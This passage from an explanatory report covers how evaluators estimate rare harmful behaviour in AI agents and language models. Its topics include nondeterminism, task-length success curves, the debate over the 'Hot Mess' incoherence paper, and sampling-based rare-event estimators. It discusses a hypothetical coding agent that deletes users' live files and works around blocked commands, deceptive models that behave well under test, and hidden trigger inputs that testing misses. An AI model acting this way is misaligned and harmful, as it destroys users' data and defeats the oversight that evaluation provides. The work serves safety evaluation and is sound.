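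The rule that governs each step still affects the outcome after the effect of the starting state has faded, because the rule applies at every step. In the two-state chain, if the chance of switching from careful to careless rises to 0.2 and the chance of switching back stays at 0.1, the long-run share of careless steps rises from 1/2 to 2/3. That increase persists, even though the effect of the starting state fades faster than before (the gap between the two starts is now multiplied by 0.7 at each step). Model updates, new standing instructions and new tools all change the rule. A developer therefore can't assume that one version's deletion rate will hold for the next just because the agent's runs are long and random.

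A target works in the same way. Suppose a thermostat closes a fifth of the gap between a room's temperature x and its target T at every step:

xₖ₊₁ = T + 0.8 (xₖ − T) + noise

With a target of 20°C, a room that starts at 10°C and one that starts at 30°C will differ by only 0.2 degrees on average after 20 steps, so nobody could tell from the temperature which room started cold. But raising the target to 25°C raises the long-run average by 5 degrees.

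People who worry that a capable AI might pursue a goal its developers did not intend have in mind a target that the AI keeps correcting towards. An agent that meets a blocked command and finds another way to do the same thing is correcting its course, as the thermostat does. Where it ends up is predictable and matters, even though its route may be unpredictable and its starting point irrelevant. The length and randomness of a run are therefore no evidence that an agent lacks a persistent aim.

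Irreversible steps also leave lasting effects. Suppose the original two-state agent has a 0.001 chance of deleting a folder at each careless step. Over the first 20 steps, an agent that starts careless spends an average of 12.5 steps careless, and one that starts careful spends 7.5. Their chances of having deleted a folder are about 1.2% and 0.75% respectively. By step 20 the two agents are almost equally likely to be careful, but any deleted folder is still gone. To assess irreversible harm, an evaluator has to add up the risk over the whole run, including early steps that no longer affect the agent's state.

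### Identical prompts, different answers

Language models offer a way to test whether frequencies can hold steady while paths vary widely. Setting a parameter called temperature to 0 turns off random sampling, so the software always picks the most probable token. The same prompt should then give the same answer every time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

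The differences come from rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, it computes (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because rounding drops the 0.1, but it computes 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

Thinking Machines showed that the order varies because servers process many users' requests in one batch and add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. One user's answer can thus depend on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers had believed that the order varied because the processors on a chip finish their work at unpredictable times, but the computations in a language model normally avoid this problem. After engineers rewrote the routines to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the software slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took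 42 seconds instead of 26.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much these differences affect test scores. They ran four models at temperature 0 on mathematics and programming problems, using 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another set-up, the same model at the same point gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the software picked "have" instead and the answers diverged. More than 90% of a small reasoning model's answers to 500 mathematics problems diverged somewhere when it used a common 16-bit number format, compared with 2.2% when it used 32-bit numbers.

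The model's score on the 500 problems was far steadier than its answers. Across the 12 set-ups, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point in the 16-bit format. On a competition test of 30 problems, it was about 9 points. The share of heads in 30 fair coin flips also has a standard deviation of about 9 points, so most of that instability may come from the size of the test. When Yuan and colleagues switched to drawing answers at random and averaged 64 runs on the same 30 problems, the standard deviation between set-ups was 0.4 points.

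These results concern common events and tiny disturbances that push in no particular direction. A user who rewrites a prompt until it gets past a safeguard is pushing in one direction, so averages over ordinary traffic don't show how likely that user is to succeed. An investigator who reruns a task at temperature 0 to find out why an agent deleted a folder may not see the deletion again, because server load may have been one of its causes.

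### Success rates on longer tasks

Averages become less dependable when evaluators extend them to tasks much longer or shorter than those they have good data on. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, put together 170 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and measured the length of each by how long people took to do it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple model fits the way agents' success falls as tasks get longer. The model has a constant hazard rate: an agent that has not yet failed always has the same chance of failing in the next minute, counted in human working time. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a decaying substance,

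S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where S(t) is the probability of success on a task of length t, and T₅₀ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the probability. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

A constant hazard would make sense if a task consists of many subtasks, the agent must succeed at all of them, and it rarely recovers from a mistake. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence for this explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best agent in the data, had a T₅₀ of 59 minutes, so a constant hazard implies 80% success on tasks of about 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error. Human performance fitted less well. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded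 at less than 1% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits the change to Gus Hamilton, who had reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve. This curve has one extra parameter, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)ᵏ)

The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for people was 0.37. Newer models had lower hazards overall but nearly the same k.

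Around the 50% point the choice of curve makes little difference. At high reliability it makes a large one. For an agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks, the two curves give these maximum task lengths:

| Success rate required | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
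| 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

For a 99% success rate, a falling hazard allows tasks only about one-seventeenth as long as a constant hazard does. On four-hour tasks, the falling hazard gives a higher success rate, 20% rather than 6%.

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with the log-logistic curve that METR uses. The log-logistic fits slightly better, but the Weibull's estimate of the task length at which agents are 99% reliable is a twentieth of the log-logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible in advance, and concludes that the 99% task lengths are deeply uncertain. A good fit in the middle of the range provides almost no support for a claim about one failure in a million, which lies much further from the data than 99% does.

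The meaning of the falling hazard is also unclear. METR's data show whether agents succeeded at tasks of various lengths, not when they went wrong, and tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose 100 runs are on easy tasks with a 1% chance of failure per step, and 100 are on hard tasks with a 20% chance. In the first step, the overall failure rate is 10.5%. After 20 steps, about 82 of the easy runs and one of the hard runs are still going, and the overall rate has dropped to 1.3%, although the hazard of each task has stayed the same. Ord had warned of this effect in 2025. Salmon raised the same difficulty with his two-headed and two-tailed coins, since a statistic for a mixture need not be true of anything in it.

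### Random errors or a wrong goal

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether AI systems fail because of noise or because they consistently pursue the wrong goal. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, each summed over all questions. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

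The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all current in the summer of 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and answered questions about safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their goals. They usually attempted each question at least 30 times. In all these settings, the models' errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

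Difficult questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty alone could produce this pattern. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. This comparison doesn't rule out another explanation, which is that on many questions a long argument can plausibly lead to more of the answer options than a short one can. Longer attempts would then disagree more whichever model made them.

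The findings on model size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed level or fell, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that minimises a mathematical function step by step. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. In another test, averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers. Agents can seldom do this because they can't average over actions they can't undo.

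Hägele and colleagues concluded that the failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a blog post about the work, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. If they are right, evaluators have less reason to search a network for hidden aims and more reason to measure how often it fails.

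In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong writer RobertM criticised both the paper's definition of incoherence and its conclusion. Because error-incoherence is a ratio, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost totally incoherent, even though it rarely errs. A rock would count as perfectly coherent. Another commenter noted that the best strategy in some games is to randomise, so a perfect player could also look incoherent.

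The definition is especially unhelpful for rare harms. If a model chooses the wrong answer to a two-option question in a fraction p of its attempts, its total error on the Brier score, one of the paper's error measures, is 2p and its squared bias is 2p². Its error-incoherence is therefore 1 − p. A model that goes wrong in 1% of attempts has an error-incoherence of 99%, whether those errors were slips or deliberate sabotage.

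RobertM objects to the conclusion because a lack of ability differs from a wrong goal. The small networks in the imitation experiment missed the lowest point because they lacked the ability to find it, so their bias is little evidence of misaligned aims. The measurement would also miss a deceptive system that behaved well during testing. RobertM also rejects a theoretical argument in the paper, that systems which optimise a fixed goal make up a vanishingly small part of all possible dynamical systems, because the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, which training produces anyway.

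The researchers conceded, in a reply written on their behalf, that parts of the text overstated what the work implied for alignment, particularly of superintelligent systems, and that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". Another commenter defended a weaker version of the conclusion, arguing that a highly capable system with the wrong goal would normally know the best way to reach it and would choose that way every time, so scattered failures are some evidence against such a system. This argument is reasonable but limited, because bias is defined only where there is a known right answer. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this restricts what they can measure about hidden goals. Their results support a link between long reasoning and inconsistent errors much better than they support a forecast about advanced AI.

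Rerunning a task is still a good way to sort failures after an incident. If an agent deletes the folder in all 30 reruns, something about the task triggers the deletion. If it does so in only one, chance plays a part, and more reruns will show how large the risk is on that task.

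## Estimating from samples how often a harm occurs

Rerunning a task helps after a failure, but before release a developer more often has a long series of tests in which nothing went wrong and has to decide how much they prove.

To estimate a rate from behaviour, an evaluator defines the target event, draws n tasks at random from a stated test distribution, runs the agent once on each and labels the results. If k runs contain the event, the estimated rate is k/n. For rare events, the random error is about 1/√k of the estimate, so a rate based on OpenAI's 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra has a random error of about 17%. Reducing this to 10% takes 100 events, which means 100 million runs for a one-in-a-million event.

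### What a clean test rules out

If k is zero, the estimate is zero, which nobody should take literally. A better question is how high the true rate could be. An agent that deletes files with probability p on each task gets through n independent tasks without a deletion with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: no failures in n independent trials puts the rate below about 3/n at 95% confidence.

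If the imaginary coding agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a deletion, its deletion rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At a million tasks a day, that would be 1,000 deletions a day. To lower this upper bound to one deletion a day, the developer would need three million test tasks without a deletion.

The rule means that an agent with a rate above the bound would have at least a 95% chance of failing at least one test. It doesn't give a 95% probability that this particular agent is below the bound. Nor does it predict 1,000 deletions, since the true rate may be far lower. The guarantee weakens if the developer tests several versions. Suppose 20 candidate versions all delete files once in 1,000 tasks. Each has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

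One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. A developer who fixes the fault and resumes testing can't count the earlier clean runs towards the total without further argument, because those runs came from a different system.

### Near-duplicate tasks and fallible judges

The rule of three assumes independent runs. Evaluators often break this assumption by building a large test set from a few templates. Suppose the 3,000 tasks are 30 variations on each of 100 basic jobs. If a fault affects either all the variations of a job or none of them, the 3,000 tasks count as only 100 independent tests. The bound rises to 3%, or 30,000 deletions a day.

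In milder cases, statisticians divide n by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of variations per job and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two variations of the same job. A correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.9. The 3,000 tasks are then worth about 770 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 3,900 deletions a day. An evaluator can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, so it is safer to write more distinct jobs than to guess.

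Running one task thousands of times is no substitute for running many different tasks, because small changes in wording can greatly change how often a harm occurs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning. By their estimate, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, answers one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes harmfully about once in eight million attempts. For one of the rewordings, the figure was 28%. An evaluator who saw ten thousand harmless answers to the original question would have learned almost nothing about that rewording. For a fixed number of runs, the best way to estimate an average over tasks is to run many different tasks once each.

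The labels are another source of error. A script can compare the user's folders before and after a task, but deciding whether the user authorised a deletion takes judgement. Large evaluations usually leave this to another language model, called the judge. If the judge catches a share s of real events and wrongly flags a share f of harmless runs, the share of runs it flags is

s × p + f × (1 − p)

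The upper bound is higher if the judge misses some deletions. If it catches 70% of them, 3,000 clean labels are consistent with up to about 1,430 deletions a day instead of 1,000. If the judge also wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000, and the true deletion rate is one in a million, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real deletion.

People can read the flagged runs and discard the false alarms. Misses are harder to find because they are among hundreds of thousands of unflagged runs. If a reviewer reads 3,000 of those and finds no deletion, then by the rule of three the judge could still be missing one deletion in every 1,000 runs. Testing the judge on known failures helps, but only with failures people have thought of. A judge that has never encountered a junction may mistake the deletion of a user's live files for routine cleanup, as the agent did.

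### Why engineers gave up on proving extreme reliability by testing

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that nobody could measure the reliability of life-critical flight software by running it. A common target for such systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night.

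They also rejected the obvious workaround of having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If each of two versions fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But experiments had shown that programmers working separately make some of the same mistakes, and checking independence at such low rates would take as much testing as the original problem required. The same objection applies when a developer multiplies an agent's failure rate by its monitor's miss rate.

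Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence updates a prior belief. If someone begins with no preference among failure rates and then sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so after a thousand clean hours we can give even odds that the next thousand will also be clean. If we count tasks instead of hours, the coding agent, with 3,000 clean tests, has a 0.3% chance of getting through its first day of a million tasks without a deletion.

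The result depends on the starting belief, or prior, and assuming that all failure rates are equally likely is pessimistic for a carefully built system. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that other evidence could justify a more favourable prior, but most of the confidence then comes from that evidence, which someone has to defend. For AI systems, this is one of the places where knowledge of a mechanism could serve as evidence.

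In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Crashes in the United States were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no deadlier than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the cars' fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before they went on sale.

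### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Driverless cars have since covered enough miles for some of the statistics to become informative. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, with human drivers in the same places and years. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 for people. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had 203, a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance.

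This average combines cities with different results. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute also had to decide which crashes to count. Companies must report minor bumps that ordinary drivers never mention to the police, so the researchers read 736 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles and judged that only 22% described something a reasonable person would have reported. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't have to publish comparable mileage.

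Waymo's own figures cover more driving. In June, Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, over more than 220 million miles. By September the total had reached 271 million miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company as claiming 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports that the reduction in serious crashes had risen to 95%.

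There is much less evidence on deaths. Waymo has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that figure assumed no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a report on the news site tucson.com, found one death in federal records for the year to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another vehicle. Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, and if this death counts too, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. RAND's national average is also a poor benchmark for Waymo, because the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

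The cars avoided the problem RAND described because minor crashes are common enough to count and each does limited harm. Regulators could let a small fleet on to the roads and learn from its record. A developer can likewise release the agent gradually and count recoverable file deletions, but this isn't an option if the first failure would be a catastrophe.

Even Waymo doesn't rely on crash counts alone. In May 2026 it suspended freeway trips in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although tucson.com found no record of a Waymo incident involving freeway construction in Phoenix.

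### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

When failures are too rare to count, researchers can get more information from each test by recording how likely the query was to cause a failure, as well as whether it did. Jones and colleagues call the chance that one answer to query x shows the target behaviour the query's elicitation probability, written P(event | x).

The highest elicitation probability in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, to predict how fast. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, their method assumes that for large n

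−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants. They estimate the constants from the ten riskiest queries in the evaluation and extend the curve to larger n.

Risk can rise quickly with the number of queries, as an invented example shows. Suppose −ln Q is 16 for the riskiest query in 100 and 8 for the riskiest in 1,000. It halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so the predicted values are 4 for 10,000 queries and 2 for 100,000. The corresponding probabilities are about 1 in 9 million, 1 in 3,000, 1.8% and 13.5%. An evaluator who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably see no harm, but the riskiest of 100,000 user queries would produce the harm about one time in seven.

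Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, though many of these probabilities were too small for the error to matter in practice. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries, instead of the riskiest ten, underestimated it in 72%.

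Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew at least 100 answers to each query and checked them for a keyword, and the average error was a factor of only 1.5. They also forecast how often different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, and the predicted probabilities were off by 0.05 on average.

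The forecasts are reliable only if new queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones and the ten riskiest tested queries already show the shape of the tail. Suppose one task in 50,000 contains a junction and the agent always deletes files when it meets one. A sample of 1,000 tasks will probably contain no junctions, and the elicitation probabilities of tasks without one don't indicate the danger. Jones and colleagues also assume that attackers don't adapt their queries to the model's answers. Their longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the evaluation, and extending the line to billions of queries is untested.

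### Sampling from an altered model

A different approach looks for rare answers to a fixed query. Evaluators make a version of the model that misbehaves more often, sample from it and correct for the change. This is importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. If p(x) is the probability that the original model produces output x and q(x) is the probability that the altered model does, the estimate from k samples of the altered model is

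(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. An output that the altered model produces 5,000 times as often as the original counts for 1/5,000. On average the estimate is exactly right, provided the altered model can produce every harmful output that the original can.

The average can conceal large errors. For example, the original model might have two harmful answers, A and B, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, while the altered model gives A half the time but B only once in a million. In 500 samples, an evaluator will see about 250 A's and almost certainly no B. The evaluator will then estimate the risk at half its true value, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error. In the rare case that one B does appear, it gets a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 20%, which is 1,000 times too high.

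Angell and colleagues shift the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, and tune the size of the change to keep the weights stable. They tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable next token, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Llama looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B up to about 1,000 samples per request, and less safe beyond that.

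Importance sampling matched the results of direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison does not test estimates much below that, because the reference values came from 10,000 runs per request, and it left out requests for which those runs produced no harmful answer. The paper also lists estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by counting.

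Angell and colleagues also used the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among requests they had set aside, with good results. But they appear to have split the 7,725 rewordings at random. If so, most of the requests they set aside had similar wordings in the evaluation set, which makes prediction easier than it would be for new topics.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, use altered models without reweighting their answers. They blend the next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a less safe variant, measure how often each of several blends complies with a harmful request, and extrapolate to the original model. If compliance falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1% over two equal steps towards the original, and one more step would reach it, they predict a rate of 0.01% for the original.

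They tried this on requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100, and predicted which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 runs. The method separated those requests from the rest as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs. This tests only ranking, so the estimated probabilities could all be ten times too low without affecting the score. The straight line is also only an observed pattern. Pernice and Aranguri report that their method beats importance sampling, but for that comparison they sampled from the less safe variant without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important.

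### Events down to one in a billion

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Wu and Hilton, was the first systematic comparison of methods for estimating how often language models produce rare outputs. It used models with one, two or four layers and no random sampling, so the input alone determined the output. The target event was the model choosing a particular token as the most likely to come next, which had a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method was allowed only 65,536 runs of the model, and Wu and Hilton could check the estimates because they had also run each model on 4.3 billion random inputs.

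They compared two kinds of method. Importance sampling used gradients (measures of how the output responds to small changes) to search for inputs that trigger the token, and the other methods extrapolated from the model's internal activations. Both kinds beat direct sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, it fails when triggering inputs exist but are too hard to find.

The ranking depended partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. With p for the true probability and q for the estimate, their score was

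p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Penalising underestimates more heavily suits safety work. But the penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite, and several methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. An evaluator in practice wouldn't have those probabilities.

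*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces this score with one that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates than overestimates. The new score is proper, meaning that no one can improve their expected score by misreporting their estimate. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens on Wu and Hilton's models and data.

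Parulekar and Liu also introduced an estimator that divides a rare event into a series of more common steps, so that a one-in-a-million event can become six steps that each have a probability of one in ten. Each step is a region of the model's activation space, closer than the last to the region where the target token scores highest. When overestimates and underestimates were about equally bad, their estimator did better than all its rivals on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the best on the two-layer model. When underestimates were much worse, an older activation method did best because it tends to overestimate. Some of the new method's worst underestimates occurred because the bell-shaped curves it fits to the activations didn't match their true tails. Since the best method depends on how bad each kind of error is, a developer should decide that before choosing one.

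An evaluator can use the same idea on an agent without looking inside the model. Suppose the agent redefines $HOME in 1 task in 1,000 and then deletes the home folder in 1 in 1,000 of those cases. Ten thousand runs will produce about ten redefinitions. Restarting the agent 1,000 times from each of those points will produce about ten deletions, for a total of 20,000 runs instead of ten million. However, all the evidence comes from ten starting points, and the estimate leaves out deletions that happen in any other way.

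Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) report the largest savings in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They point out that Angell and colleagues need examples of the target behaviour to build their altered model, which are hard to get if the behaviour is very rare. Yang and colleagues instead change the model's weights gradually, guided by a related quantity that they can measure on every run, and use a penalty to keep the altered model close to the original. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then destroys data, they suggest using the probability of the delete command as the guide.

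The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most events were the appearance of a particular word in a passage of 10 to 50 tokens. Estimates for these events can be checked accurately, because adding up a word's next-token probabilities along ordinary runs gives its rate even if the word never appears. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, in 50-token passages from GPT-2 Small, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time, compared with 92 million for direct counting.

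Training the altered model uses most of the computing, and including it cuts the saving in that test to a factor of about 950. For an event with a probability of 1 in 400, counting used about 60 times less computing. The advantage also shrank for more complicated events. When the passage had to contain three given words in any order, the greatest overall saving was a factor of 11.

None of these experiments resembles a long agent task. In importance sampling, an output's weight is the product of one ratio for every token, so small deviations accumulate. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. A typical weight is then off by a factor of about 2 over 50 tokens, but by several billion over the 50,000 tokens of a long agent task, where a handful of runs will determine the whole estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce the problem by letting the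 altered model write only the beginning of an answer, but they tested single answers from models that do not write out their reasoning first.

Most of these methods also go beyond purely behavioural evaluation:

| Method | What it needs besides inputs and outputs | How far researchers have checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct counting | Nothing | Rates above about 3/n |
| Jones and colleagues | Next-token probabilities, or nothing if the evaluator samples repeatedly | Highest risk among up to 90,000 queries |
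| Angell and colleagues | Activations and an altered model | Harmful answers, to about 1 in 10,000 |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Next-token scores and a less safe variant | Ranking of requests, to about 1 in 100,000 |
| Wu and Hilton | Gradients or activations | Single tokens in tiny models, to 1 in a billion |
| Parulekar and Liu | Activations and gradients | The same tokens and models |
| Yang and colleagues | Gradients and altered weights | Words in short passages, to 1 in a billion |

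An outside evaluator who can only send queries to a company's model can use only direct counting, the repeated-sampling version of Jones and colleagues' method and, where the company allows them, restarts from intermediate points. A method can also use a model's internals without explaining them. For example, Angell and colleagues can estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer without learning why. Other researchers try to estimate these probabilities from the weights with little or no sampling.

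### What every estimate takes for granted

All these methods require someone to specify the inputs. Wu and Hilton write their input distribution as a formula, Jones and colleagues assume that future queries resemble tested ones, and Yang and colleagues hold the prompt fixed. The evaluator who tested the coding agent only in its sandbox could not have used any of these methods to discover that the test inputs differed from real use, so developers need to check for that separately.

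The methods also need a reliable detector. Yang and colleagues can tell with certainty whether a word appears in a passage, but nobody can identify harmful advice or unauthorised deletions so reliably. A sampling method estimates the probability that the detector flags an output, which may differ from the probability of harm. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the estimate will settle near 1 in 10,000 even for a model whose true rate is one in a billion, and more samples will only make the wrong figure more precise. Missed harms are more dangerous than false alarms. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm in ways the judge doesn't recognise, and an estimate based on that judge would leave those harms out.

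## Checking that the tests represent the conditions of use

Suppose the imaginary coding agent always deletes live files when it meets a junction, and one evaluation task in a million contains a junction. An evaluator who runs 100,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing no junctions, and so no deletions. The evaluator will then use the rule of three to report a deletion rate below 3 in 100,000, which is true of the evaluation tasks. But at a company where half the tasks involve a junction, the agent will delete live files in half the tasks.

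A test result does limit the rate in use if the evaluator knows how far the two sets of inputs differ. If no kind of input is more than W times as common in use as in testing, then

p(use) ≤ W × p(test)

because no part of the average can grow by more than a factor of W. If W is 10, a test rate below 3 in 100,000 means a rate in use below 3 in 10,000. For the company with the junctions W is 500,000, which puts the limit above 1, and for an input that never occurs in the evaluation there is no limit at all.

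### How wrong the estimate can be

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that no clever analysis of the test results can rescue the estimate in a case like this. The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on certain trigger inputs. The evaluator has to estimate the average loss in use, where loss runs from 0 for a harmless output to 1 for the worst. The result depends on four quantities:

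- ε is the probability that a test input is a trigger.
- δ is the probability that an input in use is a trigger.
- L is the gap between the unsafe model's average loss on triggers and its average loss on other inputs.
- m is the number of tests, drawn independently from the test distribution.

Whatever method the evaluator uses, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

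In the junction example, ε is one in a million, m is 100,000, δ is 0.5 and L is 1. The bound is therefore 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. This is an error of 11 percentage points, but the evaluator hoped to measure rates of a few in 100,000.

With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, no test contains a trigger. The two models then produce the same results, so the evaluator must give the same estimate for both, although the right answer is 0 for one and 0.5 for the other. An estimate of 0.25 is wrong by 0.25 either way, and any other estimate is worse for one of the models. This argument gives a lower bound on the error of about 0.23. The published bound is lower because Srivastava's proof loses a factor of two. More tests help only if there are enough to include a trigger. Three million tests would lower the published bound to 0.006.

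The theorem gives a precise form to an old point about testing. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that engineers test mostly on clear roads and sell to someone who drives only in snow. As Srivastava acknowledges, the proof constructs the worst case, so it doesn't show that real models have such hidden faults. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator can't choose the tests. In practice, an evaluator who knows about junctions can include a thousand of them in the evaluation.

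A second theorem covers evaluators who choose each input in the light of earlier answers. Its bound is

(εL/4) × (1 − mε)

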